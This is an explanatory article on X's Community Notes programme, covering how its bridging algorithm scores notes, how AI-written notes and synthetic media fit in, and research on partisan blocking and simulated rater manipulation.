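# Community Notes and AI-generated content: can agreement across viewpoints label synthetic media?

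## What Community Notes is and how it meets AI-generated content

Community Notes is a programme on X, formerly Twitter, that lets users attach short corrections or missing context to other people's posts. Anyone who meets a few conditions can sign up to write notes and rate those of other contributors. X shows a note publicly only when raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This kind of ranking is called *bridging*. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can recompute the results. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have introduced their own versions since 2024.

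Twitter designed Community Notes for misleading claims made by people. Contributors now also use it to flag AI-generated pictures and videos. Since September 2025, AI systems have been writing notes too, and they now write a large share of them.

### The life of a note

A post on X claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. There is no credible evidence for this, and a contributor proposed a note refuting it the same day. About three hours later, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, raters had found the note helpful, which is the requirement for a note to appear publicly under a post.

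The writer of such a note has to qualify first. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions: six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record under its rules. Newcomers can only rate notes. Under a scheme that Twitter introduced in 2022, they start with a "rating impact" score of zero, which rises when their rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. They can write notes once the score reaches five. They therefore qualify by predicting the verdict of other raters, a skill close to judging the facts correctly but not quite the same.

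X limits notes to 280 characters and requires each one to link to a source, according to its developer documentation. The writer also marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading, because a note can defend a post as well as correct it. Notes that defend a post often begin with "NNN", for "Note Not Needed". Contributors can write a note on any post. Other users can request a note, and if enough of them ask about the same post, X alerts contributors with a strong record of writing notes.

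At this stage only contributors see the note. Each rater says whether it is helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can pick reasons, such as insufficient sourcing or a missed key point. Contributors do all of this anonymously. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview, the programme's designers Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that the first design put names on notes, but early contributors did not want theirs attached to a correction of the President.

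Every note begins with the status Needs More Ratings, and only notes that reach Helpful appear in public. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports that a note effectively needs five ratings to reach Not Helpful and ten to reach Helpful. A note that one side likes but the other has not endorsed stays at Needs More Ratings instead of dropping to Not Helpful because, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, raters from the other side might still endorse it. Needs More Ratings therefore includes both notes that few people have rated and notes that many people have rated without agreeing. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, while the rest had enough ratings for a verdict but no agreement.

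X never displays most notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024 and found that X had displayed 10.0 per cent of them. X keeps recalculating a note's status as new ratings arrive, and 30.2 per cent of the displayed notes later lost their Helpful status and disappeared from the post. The same happened to the Kennedy note. An account called Shadow of Ezra asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note had fallen back to Needs More Ratings. The appeal may have caused the change, but Chuai and colleagues found that display itself brings a rush of new ratings, many of them hostile, so the timing alone does not show how much the appeal contributed.

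X stops recalculating a note's status after two weeks and locks it, so a note that raters have rated down by then stays down. This rule comes from a passage of X's guide, quoted by a rater and preserved in the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024).

X's staff do not decide which notes are shown, except when a note breaks the platform's rules. X states that its teams cannot edit notes. A post's author who objects to a note can request additional review, but this brings more ratings from contributors, not a review by the company. Baxter and Coleman's team say they have never changed the status of an individual note and have no way to do so. If something goes wrong, their only option is to switch off the whole system.

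### From Birdwatch to a rule that other platforms copied

The idea for Community Notes dates from the end of 2019. Twitter, like its competitors, then relied on internal staff and partnerships with professional media organisations to decide what was misleading. Both took days to assess a single claim, and many users did not want either to decide. In January 2021 Twitter began a pilot called Birdwatch, with 500 people on the first day. The company was so unsure what they would write that it kept the notes on a separate site instead of on the posts.

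In the pilot, a note became Helpful if at least 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful, and Not Helpful if 29 per cent or fewer did, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The 84 per cent threshold offers little protection because raters choose which notes to rate.

Suppose 100 people rate a note correcting a politician of party B: 88 supporters of party A, who all approve, and 12 supporters of B, who all object. Under a simple count, the note scores 88 per cent and is shown. If the two parties had turned out in equal numbers, the same note would have scored 50 per cent and failed. Blocking a note is easier still, since 17 objectors in 100 are enough, whatever its merits. During the pilot, contributors did tend to approve notes by people on their own side and reject notes by opponents. Another problem,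 which Baxter gives as a reason for dropping simple counts, was that anyone could see exactly how many votes they needed, because the data and the code were both public.

Under bridging, the effect of a rating depends on who gives it. X's *Introduction* to the programme tells users that it "doesn't work by majority rules". The software compares each rater's past ratings with everyone else's to find out who tends to rate alike. In the example, the 88 supporters of A have often rated alike before, so their approval shows little beyond the fact that the note suits A, and another hundred of them would add almost nothing. Approval from some of the 12 would shift the result. Raters don't have to declare a party, because the software uses the rating histories to estimate a number that places each of them in a camp. In practice, this number tracks political leaning.

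A bloc of raters therefore can no longer push a note through on numbers alone, but it can still block many notes by withholding agreement. When raters who usually disagree cannot agree on a note, none appears, and the designers accept that. They also point out that many notes get through even on bitter subjects, typically when they address something concrete, such as bombing footage that is two years old and from another conflict.

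Twitter made the switch on 28 February 2022 and announced it to contributors with a banner in the rating interface. Bertani and colleagues found that ratings divided less neatly along partisan lines afterwards. Twitter opened the programme to the whole United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

AI-generated media prompted the next change. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by an account that posed as Bloomberg News and had a paid verification mark. A week later, on 30 May, the company extended notes to images. Gizmodo (2023) reported the change and added that Elon Musk had by then gutted the trust and safety team that would originally have handled such fakes. Contributors could now attach a note to a picture, and the software would show it on other posts with the same picture. According to Popular Science's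 *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, the pilot covered only posts with a single image, and only contributors with a writing impact of 10 could use it. Twitter set the matching to miss some copies rather than mark the wrong pictures. Matching now also covers video. It matters a great deal for synthetic media because one note can reach copies of a fake within minutes, though a mistaken note on a genuine picture can spread just as fast.

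Other companies followed. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, and Meta announced its programme on 7 January 2025 (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025). Meta dropped its third-party fact-checkers in the United States and, in April 2025, launched notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads using X's open-source algorithm. TikTok followed a few months later. Meta's conditions for joining are close to X's. Contributors must be at least 18 and have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta sets no fixed number of ratings for agreement. It told its Oversight Board that the number depends on who the raters are and how many of those who usually disagree find the note helpful (Oversight Board, *Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025).

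### Three places where AI can enter

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorts the misleading pictures and videos that contributors have written notes on into miscaptioned media (real footage with a false context), edited media and AI-generated media. Miscaptioned media is still by far the most common. In one example from the paper, a note on a synthetic image points readers to satellite imagery of the place, where the building looks different. A rater can check that without knowing how to spot the flaws that generators leave. Notes are also no longer X's only response to AI-generated posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that in November 2026 the company was testing software that tags them without involving contributors.

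AI can also write the notes. X let the first AI note writer join on 2 September 2025, through an interface open to outside developers. An automated account first has to pass checks on its links, tone and likely helpfulness. Raters then see its notes with a line in purple text identifying them as AI-generated, and the notes go through the same ratings and algorithm as anyone else's. X's own Community Writer produced 52 per cent of all Helpful notes in June 2026, and DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X still states in its *Introduction* that it "doesn't write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules. The claim about writing is out of date, but the claim about rating still holds as far as the published design goes, since the interface lets software propose and delete notes, not rate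 them.

The remaining possibility is that software operates a rater's account. The programme has no purple text or admission test for this case, because raters are officially supposed to be people. The safeguard is mostly the sign-up check. The Birdwatch-era guide, Twitter's *Signing up*, required a phone number that came from a trusted American carrier and was not used by any other Birdwatch account. It explained that this made it "more likely" that contributors were real people and not bots. That wording is fair, because a phone number ties an account to a subscriber at enrolment but doesn't show who or what reads the notes a year later. An undisclosed machine rater would do more damage than a bad AI-written note, since ratings are supposed to catch bad notes.

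Apart from the problem of false raters, bridging is used for two separate tasks involving AI. Flagging a generated post is a problem of knowledge, because someone has to find out where a picture came from and raters have to recognise sound evidence. Approving an AI-written note is a problem of selection. X's team trained one of the two models behind the Community Writer on what people had previously found helpful, and another component withdraws notes whose first few ratings look poor. This makes the writer better at winning raters' approval, but whether it also becomes more accurate depends on how closely approval corresponds to accuracy. Both tasks can arise on the same post when an AI writer proposes a note on an AI-generated video.

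### Helpful is not the same as true

Raters vote on whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true, as the designers intended. One of the designers, Emily Thai, says that nobody on the project uses the words "fact check". Coleman doubts that a correct note is worth displaying if its intended readers will find it unfair and learn nothing from it. Drawing on earlier work on the programme, Mohammadi and colleagues contrast professional fact-checkers, who seek truth established by evidence, with Community Notes, which relies on consensus among people with different perspectives.

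The designers expect notes that win agreement to be accurate as well. Baxter argues that people who disagree substantially tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also accurate. This is plausible because people have good reason to look for faults in a note that embarrasses their side, so a note they approve has survived a critical reading. There is also evidence for this, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, where a medical team judged 97 per cent of the notes it examined entirely accurate.

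Still, whether a note is rated helpful doesn't always match whether it is true. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found that 74 per cent of accurate notes on the 2024 US presidential election never reached the public. False notes that both camps rate helpful should be rare on topics where the camps are checking each other's claims. But when they have no disagreement, nobody is looking for faults, and Baxter concedes that raters will then accept a note even if "the source isn't quite as good". Many AI-generated pictures are about such topics. Supporters of both parties may have no interest in defending a picture of a flooded street, and if it fools one group it will probably fool the other.

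## How the algorithm scores a note

The ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Nearly every cell is empty because each rater rates only a tiny fraction of the notes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) used X's public data for June 2026. After they dropped the notes with the fewest ratings and the least active raters, they had 1.07 million raters, 2.33 million notes and 212.9 million ratings, which fill about one cell in 12,000.

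X's software looks for a much smaller set of numbers that reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. One of them, the note score, largely determines whether the public sees the note. The technique, matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems, which use it to predict what a customer will like. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) adapted it for Twitter, where they worked. Recommenders use the part of a person's approval that comes from their own tastes, whereas Twitter's version removes that part and measures how much approval remains.

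### The four parts of a rating

The model predicts the rating that a rater, u, will give a note, n, by adding four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The Greek letter μ (mu) is a single number for the whole system that represents how readily raters call notes helpful in general. The term i_u is the individual rater's leniency, which is high for someone who rates nearly every note helpful and low for someone who rarely does. The term i_n is the note score, which represents how helpful the note is regardless of who rates it. The model multiplies f_u and f_n, the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note.

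The product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. Suppose μ + i_u is 0.17 for every rater, and a note has a score of 0.1 and a viewpoint of +0.8. The model predicts a rating of 0.67 from a rater at +0.5 and −0.13 from a rater at −0.5. The model doesn't limit predictions to between 0 and 1, and in practice −0.13 means a firm "not helpful". For a rater at zero, the model predicts 0.27 however slanted the note is.

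The software estimates all of these numbers together from the ratings. There are about nine million of them, for some three million notes and 1.5 million raters, and the software recomputes them every hour, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a study of the scoring rule and its side effects. The software has no information about what the viewpoint axis means, or even which end is which, because flipping the sign of every viewpoint score would leave all the predictions the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the axis with independent ideology scales in 13 countries and found that it lines up with left and right.

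### Why one-sided support counts for little

The software picks the numbers that make the following total as small as possible:

sum over all ratings of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The squared differences measure how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The remaining terms penalize every number the model estimates for being far from zero, a standard precaution that keeps a model from fitting extreme values to only a few ratings. The penalty also serves a second purpose here, because it is five times heavier on the leniency and note scores (0.15) than on the viewpoint scores (0.03).

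In the earlier example, all 88 supporters of party A approved the note and all 12 supporters of party B rejected it. A high note score would not fit this pattern, because it would also raise the predicted ratings of B's supporters, making the prediction badly wrong for all of them. A large viewpoint score on A's side predicts both groups' ratings correctly, so the fitted model accounts for the split through f_u·f_n and i_n stays modest.

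Now suppose that only A's supporters have rated the note, and all of them like it. A high note score or a strong slant towards A would fit these ratings equally well, so the penalties determine how the model divides the approval between the two. The penalty on slant is smaller, so the model attributes much of the approval to slant. The share depends on how far the supporters are from the centre. If they are all at +0.5, about 44 per cent of their approval beyond the normal level goes to the note score. If they are all at +1, only 17 per cent does. Approval from people far out on one side therefore does little to raise a note's score.

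Wojcik and colleagues chose the lopsided penalty because they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones, which the platform would make more visible. Before settling on matrix factorisation, they compared it with a simple supermajority vote in a December 2021 survey of Twitter users outside the programme. Democrats rated the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. The old voting rule had been picking notes that Republicans liked noticeably less, and the new method made up much of the difference without losing Democrats.

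### A single axis of disagreement

People disagree about more than left and right, and the formula allows a viewpoint to be more than one number. It could be a pair, such as a political position and an attitude to scientific authority, with the model adding up the products for each dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension in 2022 and found that it barely helped, as the typical error on held-out ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. It also made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They had only 124,241 usable ratings, and a model with more dimensions can easily fit noise in a dataset that small. They kept one dimension and expected to add more as the programme grew.

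The programme has grown about 1,700-fold since then, but X's code still uses one dimension, "to avoid overfitting". That reason is now weaker. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on the full data, adding a second dimension improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third added little. The main axis was again left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics, and it is largely independent of party. Two people who vote the same way can still disagree completely about whether a government statistic is worth citing. If both approve a note, they have bridged a real disagreement, but a model with one axis places them at the same point and doesn't count their approval as agreement across viewpoints.

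This may have a practical downside. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the trust axis, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest out on it. Adding the trust axis to the model would not by itself get the second group published, because their two-axis model gives those notes the same low scores as the one-axis model does. It would show that raters at one end of the trust axis find the notes helpful, which the present model treats as weak overall support. Whether to publish such notes is a choice about the rule, which Andreou and Sirivianos leave open.

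Research on parliaments gives another reason not to treat the single axis as a fact about people. Political scientists have long fitted similar models to parliamentary votes, and one left-right line usually explains most of them. But in a strongly polarised parliament, votes fall along party lines even when members privately differ on several issues, so a one-dimensional result may reflect the conditions of voting more than members' opinions. If a system fixes the number of dimensions in advance, its output cannot show whether this has happened.

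### What a note needs in order to appear

A note becomes Helpful if its score, i_n, is at least 0.40. Wojcik and colleagues set that threshold in 2022, and the main scorer still uses it. A note becomes Not Helpful if its score is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between stay at Needs More Ratings.

X has since added a requirement that the viewpoint score f_n lie between −0.5 and +0.5, so a note with a strong slant stays hidden even if its helpfulness score is high enough. The note also needs at least five ratings, and the "helpful" ratings must outnumber the "not helpful" ones by a minimum margin. Other filters also apply, some of which use the reasons that raters tick.

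The software runs the fit twice. After the first run, it gives every note a provisional status and checks how well each rater's early ratings matched those statuses. In the 2022 version, a rater had to match the status of at least 66 per cent of the notes that got a verdict. Only ratings that were among a note's first five and made within 48 hours of its creation counted, so that nobody could build up a good record by copying a known result. Contributors who also wrote notes needed at least five provisionally Helpful notes for each Not Helpful one, and an average note score of at least 0.05. These requirements removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, and the second run used the remaining ratings to produce the final statuses. A rater who keeps dissenting from the consensus is therefore excluded, whether or not the dissent was justified.

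### Three notes, worked through

A single note's score can be calculated by hand if the raters' parameters are held fixed. Suppose μ + i_u is 0.17 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint factor, f_u, is either +0.5 or −0.5. Then only i_n and f_n are unknown.

The penalties act like extra ratings, which Laprevotte calls "ghost ratings". Laprevotte calculates that, with the scaling in X's software, the penalty on i_n pulls it towards zero as strongly as 8.97 extra raters with no opinion either way would. The figure is 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. The penalty on f_n is equivalent to a fifth as many ratings, or 1.79.

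Take a note that 30 raters on the plus side all approve and 10 on the minus side all reject. Subtracting 0.17 from each rating leaves 0.83 for an approval and −0.17 for a rejection, which add up to 23.2. The raters' viewpoints add up to 10, and so do their squares. Multiplying each adjusted rating by the rater's viewpoint and adding gives 13.3. The total error is smallest where two equations hold:

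48.97 × i_n + 10 × f_n = 23.2

10 × i_n + 11.79 × f_n = 13.3

The 48.97 is the 40 real ratings plus 8.97 imaginary ones, and the 11.79 is the sum of squares plus 1.79. The solution is i_n = 0.294 and f_n = 0.878. The table compares this note with two others on which the sides agree.

| Note | Plus side approving | Minus side approving | Overall approval | i_n | f_n | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
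| One-sided | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 75% | 0.294 | 0.878 | Needs More Ratings |
| Agreed, 40 ratings | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.515 | 0 | Helpful |
| Agreed, 10 ratings | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.332 | 0 | Needs More Ratings |

The one-sided note fails both the score and slant conditions. Without a viewpoint term in the model, the same 40 ratings would give it a score of 23.2 ÷ 48.97, or 0.47, and X would show it. With the term, the model roughly averages the two sides as though equal numbers from each had rated the note. One side approves at 100 per cent and the other at zero, so the average is 50 per cent. Subtracting 0.17 leaves 0.33, which the ghost ratings reduce to 0.29. Increasing the number of supporters from 30 to 1,000, so that 99 per cent of all raters approve, would raise the score only to 0.34.

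For the two agreed notes, the viewpoints cancel out, so each note's score is the sum of its adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus 8.97. The score is 25.2 ÷ 48.97 for the note with 40 ratings and 6.3 ÷ 18.97 for the note with 10.

The one-sided note would have failed even without the limit on f_n, but the limit matters when the supporters are closer to the centre. Suppose 30 raters at +0.3 all approve a note and nobody else rates it. Its score is 0.47, comfortably over the threshold, because the model attributes less of their approval to slant when they are near the middle. But f_n is 0.71, so the note stays hidden. The limit also blocks a note with many ratings that has unanimous support on one side and 40 per cent on the other. The average of the two sides is 70 per cent and the score is about 0.53, but the gap between the sides puts f_n at about 0.6, which is too high.

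### The threshold also measures volume

The agreed notes in the table have identical approval on both sides, and X shows one and not the other. All that separates them is the number of people who rated them. Laprevotte puts the relation in a formula. If k is the number of ratings and r̄ the average rating after the model has removed leniency and viewpoint, then

i_n = r̄ × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

A note with few ratings therefore needs a much higher approval rate than a note with many. With the constants from the worked example and equal numbers of raters on each side, a note needs about 93 per cent approval at 10 ratings (so all ten must approve), 75 per cent at 20 and 61 per cent at 100.

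The calculation depends on the figure of 8.97, and researchers reconstructing the code do not agree on it. Andreou and Sirivianos, who also say they follow X's implementation, apply the 0.15 without rescaling, which would make the penalty worth only 0.15 of a rating. The score would then hardly constrain a unanimously approved note, although the other filters might. With Laprevotte's 8.97, such a note reaches the threshold at nine ratings, which fits better with the X team's statement that a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach Helpful.

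Shrinking scores towards zero makes it less likely that a mediocre note will pass by chance when few people have rated it. If half of the raters on each side would find a note helpful, its adjusted rating in the long run is 0.33, and it should stay hidden. But if only ten people rate it, six or more will approve about 38 per cent of the time, and without shrinkage six approvals would be enough to pass. With shrinkage it needs all ten, which happens about once in a thousand times. Shrinkage also makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through.

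Sound notes can fail to pass because few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes with the status Needs More Ratings that met every other main condition in a reconstruction of X's scorer. For 178,783 of them, 33.7 per cent, the average adjusted rating was already above 0.40, so they would pass if they got more ratings of the same kind. Often they don't. Among those old enough for their whole rating period to be known, 44.3 per cent got no ratings after their first day from contributors who had earned the right to write notes, and 68.8 per cent got none after the third.

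The 33.7 per cent is best read as an upper estimate of good notes lost. It rests on the assumption that later raters would have resembled the early ones, and some of these notes will have cleared 0.40 by luck, as the mediocre note above might. The reconstruction is also approximate. When fitted on all the ratings, it passed 77.8 per cent of the notes that X's main scorer had published. Even so, a large group of notes seems to lack attention rather than agreement, and attention depends on how many contributors see the post. Laprevotte proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison to notes that X has already published.

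### How an approving rating can lower the score

Under this formula, approval can lower a note's score in two ways.

If ten more people, all further out at +1, approve the one-sided note with its strong slant to the plus side, its score drops slightly, from 0.294 to 0.287. The model had predicted a rating of about 1.34 from each of them, because they and the note lean so strongly the same way, but the highest rating they can give is 1. Their approval therefore falls short of the prediction, and the note's score drops when the software refits it. This moves the note further from being shown, even though its overall approval has risen from 75 to 80 per cent.

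A note can also lose its place through lukewarm approval. Suppose nine people on each side rate a note, and seven of each nine approve. The note scores 0.406, so X can show it. Then three raters at the centre call it "somewhat helpful", which gives it 0.5 each time. These ratings count as support because the model predicts only 0.17 for a note with no merit. But the difference, 0.33, is less than the 0.40 that a note has to average, so after the third such rating the score is 0.398 and X can no longer show the note.

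A full "helpful" from a lenient rater can have the same effect. If someone approves so many notes that the model predicts a rating of 0.65 from them, their 1 adds only 0.35. According to Laprevotte, any supporting rating worth less than 0.40 after the adjustments counts against a note near the boundary.

A "somewhat helpful" rating can lower a note's score, just as a good but unexceptional mark can lower a student's average. Yet a rater who chooses it presumably means to help the note appear, or at least not to remove it. Chuai and colleagues found that hostile ratings account for some of the notes that lose Helpful status after display, but a note just above 0.40 can also fall below it because of mild approval alone.

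### What X has added since

The 2022 formula is now the core of a larger system. X runs several versions of the model, including some for particular topics and groups of raters. Each version still represents a viewpoint with one number.

Some of the additions delay notes before they are shown as Helpful. According to X's guide to ranking notes, as revised in March 2025, every note that qualifies for Helpful waits at least 30 minutes so that more ratings can come in. A separate model then predicts whether the note will keep its status. Its inputs include how the ratings divide between the two sides and the centre, whether they arrived in a burst, and how raters have treated other notes on the same post. For example, if many people have said that a post needs no note, a new note on it will probably meet the same objection. If the prediction is unfavourable, the note can wait up to 180 minutes.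 X tuned this model to delay no more than 60 per cent of the notes that end up securely Helpful. The matrix factorisation still decides the final status, so the delay cannot reject a note by itself.

X also made it easier for a note to become Not Helpful. In the worked example, a note would reach −0.08 only if fewer than about 9 per cent of raters approved of it, even with a great many ratings, so many bad notes would stay at Needs More Ratings. Like the rule for Helpful, the added rule requires the two sides to agree. A note becomes Not Helpful if raters on both sides mostly reject it. There must be at least three raters from each side, neither side's average rating may exceed 0.4, and the mean of the two averages may not exceed 0.3.

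The R Street Institute describes another addition, a gate labelled FIRM_REJECT in the data, that blocks a note when its early ratings show a sharp political split. The gate can stop a note that has dozens of mostly favourable ratings, even if the other side has simply not rated it. The formula already tends to hold back such notes, but the gate explicitly blocks them. With the constants from the worked example, unanimous approval from raters at +0.5 alone can't lift a note above about 0.37, however many of them there are.

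It is less clear whether such a note can recover. R Street explains that one-sided notes stay at Needs More Ratings because the other side might still endorse them, but elsewhere in the same study it treats notes behind the gate as ones that more ratings cannot rescue. The difference matters a good deal for a correction that one camp sees first and whose other potential supporters arrive a few hours later.

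The largest change to the scoring came in late 2025, when X added a second scorer, which it calls the Gaussian model. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) presents the model's pilot that November as X's answer to complaints that notes appear too slowly. Laprevotte says the model entered production on 10 November. It scores a note after the main scorer does and can publish notes with fewer ratings than the main scorer requires, but it still places raters on the same kind of single axis.

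Because of such additions, a note's score in the main model no longer determines whether X publishes it. Laprevotte used the reconstructed main model to score the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026. Only 59.2 per cent met both conditions, a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint within 0.5 of zero. Flaws in the reconstruction explain some of the shortfall, but the other scorers clearly explain part of it. Of the notes that the reconstruction passed at X's own settings, 88 per cent had been published by at least one scorer in X's system, but only 55 per cent by the main one.

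## Whether the rule withstands partisan voting

Bridging is meant to stop party loyalty from deciding which notes appear. That involves three claims: a partisan bloc cannot push its own notes through, it cannot block notes it dislikes, and raters become less partisan once voting by party stops working. None has been proved because, as Laprevotte points out, nobody has formally worked out what bridging guarantees. Researchers have to test the claims on X's public ratings or on simulated raters, and only the first holds up well.

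### Pushing a one-sided note through

The formula gives so little credit for one-sided support that even 1,000 approvals from one camp left the note in the worked example short of the threshold. Among real notes with at least 50 ratings, X had published 18.3 per cent by June 2026. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that it had published only 0.45 per cent of those that split raters sharply between left and right without also dividing them over trust in institutions. They inferred the split from the same ratings that X uses, so this is partly a check that the software follows its own formula. It also suggests that the scorers X has added since 2022 have not let notes with one-sided support bypass the formula.

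The figures on whose posts get notes are harder to interpret. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at posts in the United States for which contributors had proposed notes, and found that X displayed a note on 12.9 per cent of those by right-leaning accounts and 8.3 per cent of those by left-leaning ones. The displayed notes had to win support from both sides, so this gap is not clear evidence of a left-leaning bloc. The figures also cover only posts that still existed when the researchers collected the data. Authors had deleted 33.4 per cent of posts with a displayed note, against 15.1 per cent of the others. If left-leaning authors are more likely to delete posts with displayed notes, the gap would appear even if raters treated both sides alike.

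The protection assumes that raters who seem to be on the other side really are, which a determined bloc could try to fake.

### Blocking a note by refusing to agree

If camps often block notes by withholding approval, we would expect X to publish a smaller share of notes on the most divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort notes into ten topics. For each topic, the table gives the share of notes that X had published and their average distance from the centre of the left–right axis, where a larger number means a stronger slant.

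| Topic | Published | Average slant |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| All notes | 10.9% | 0.39 |

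The keywords are mostly English and matched only 21 per cent of notes, but the pattern is strong. X publishes notes on scams about four times as often as notes on immigration.

Notes about elections in several countries also became Helpful less often than notes overall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about each election with all notes written from a month before the vote to a week after it. In the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9 per cent of the election notes became Helpful, against 14.7 per cent of all notes. The gap was smaller in the 2024 British election (8.2 against 10.9 per cent), the 2024 French one (12.8 against 16.8) and the 2025 German one (8.6 against 11.9). The rates were lower still for prominent partisan accounts. X displayed a note on about 3 per cent of the Elon Musk posts for which contributors had proposed one, and on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such posts from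 Kamala Harris's campaign.

A low publication rate doesn't prove that partisans are blocking good notes. Many notes on politicians' posts are probably just attacks on an opponent, which the rule should hold back. Plainly false claims provide better evidence. In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, contributors wrote about fifty notes to debunk it, but none appeared because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check. Before the November midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no notes on 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it checked on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study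 says* (2026). Some of those posts may never have had a proposed note, so partisan rating may not explain the whole figure.

Agreement on political posts is still possible. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that Meta's programme put notes on politicians' posts during the midterms, although not all of them checked a fact. The choice of source also matters. In the United States, 21.3 per cent of notes citing professional fact-checkers reached Helpful status, well above the average. The rate was 26.9 per cent for right-leaning writers and 17.6 per cent for left-leaning ones. Right-leaning writers usually correct left-leaning posts, and left-leaning contributors cite fact-checkers more often, so right-leaning writers who cite them are probably offering evidence that the other side already trusts.

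### What simulated raters show

Real ratings can't show how many good notes the rule loses, because there is no agreed list of the notes that deserved to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated notes and raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true slant, and each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a viewpoint. Each vote depended on the sum of the four terms in X's formula, with a little noise. A rater had a 95 per cent chance of voting "helpful" at a sum of 0.6, and a 95 per cent chance of voting "not helpful" at 0.4. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed X's data, for a total of about 1.84 million simulated ratings.

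They ran X's published code on these ratings and compared its verdicts with the true values. A note counted as truly helpful if its true values met X's main criteria for score and slant.

In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the code withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it withheld 30 to 40 per cent in the mildest setting and more than 40 per cent in most others, even though all of these raters were honest. The share withheld passed 80 per cent when raters varied a lot in leniency, and it also grew when they mostly rated notes from their own side.

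The code published unhelpful notes less often, rarely more than 20 per cent of them, which fits the evidence that one-sided notes are hard to get published. But when the notes were strongly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those published were unhelpful. Both results are possible because few notes in that setting fell within the slant limit, so a small fraction of the very large pool of unhelpful notes outnumbered the helpful notes that were published.

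These error rates are less serious than they sound, because nearly everyone likes the notes close to the 0.40 threshold. With the settings that Truong and colleagues use for their later tests, about nine in ten simulated raters would approve of a politically neutral note with a true score of 0.35, which counts as unhelpful. About 97 per cent would approve of one at 0.45, which counts as helpful. These two notes are hard to tell apart from a few dozen ratings, and confusing them does little harm. In the mildest setting, the published notes were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

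Deliberate suppression does far more damage. Truong and colleagues added "bad raters" who vote normally on poor notes but usually reject any note good enough to publish. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, every helpful note stayed hidden and every published note was unhelpful. In another version, the bad raters rejected only good notes that leaned to one side. When about 20 per cent of raters did this, all the targeted notes disappeared, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If the honest raters were also polarised or chose notes by side, as few as 5 per cent could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

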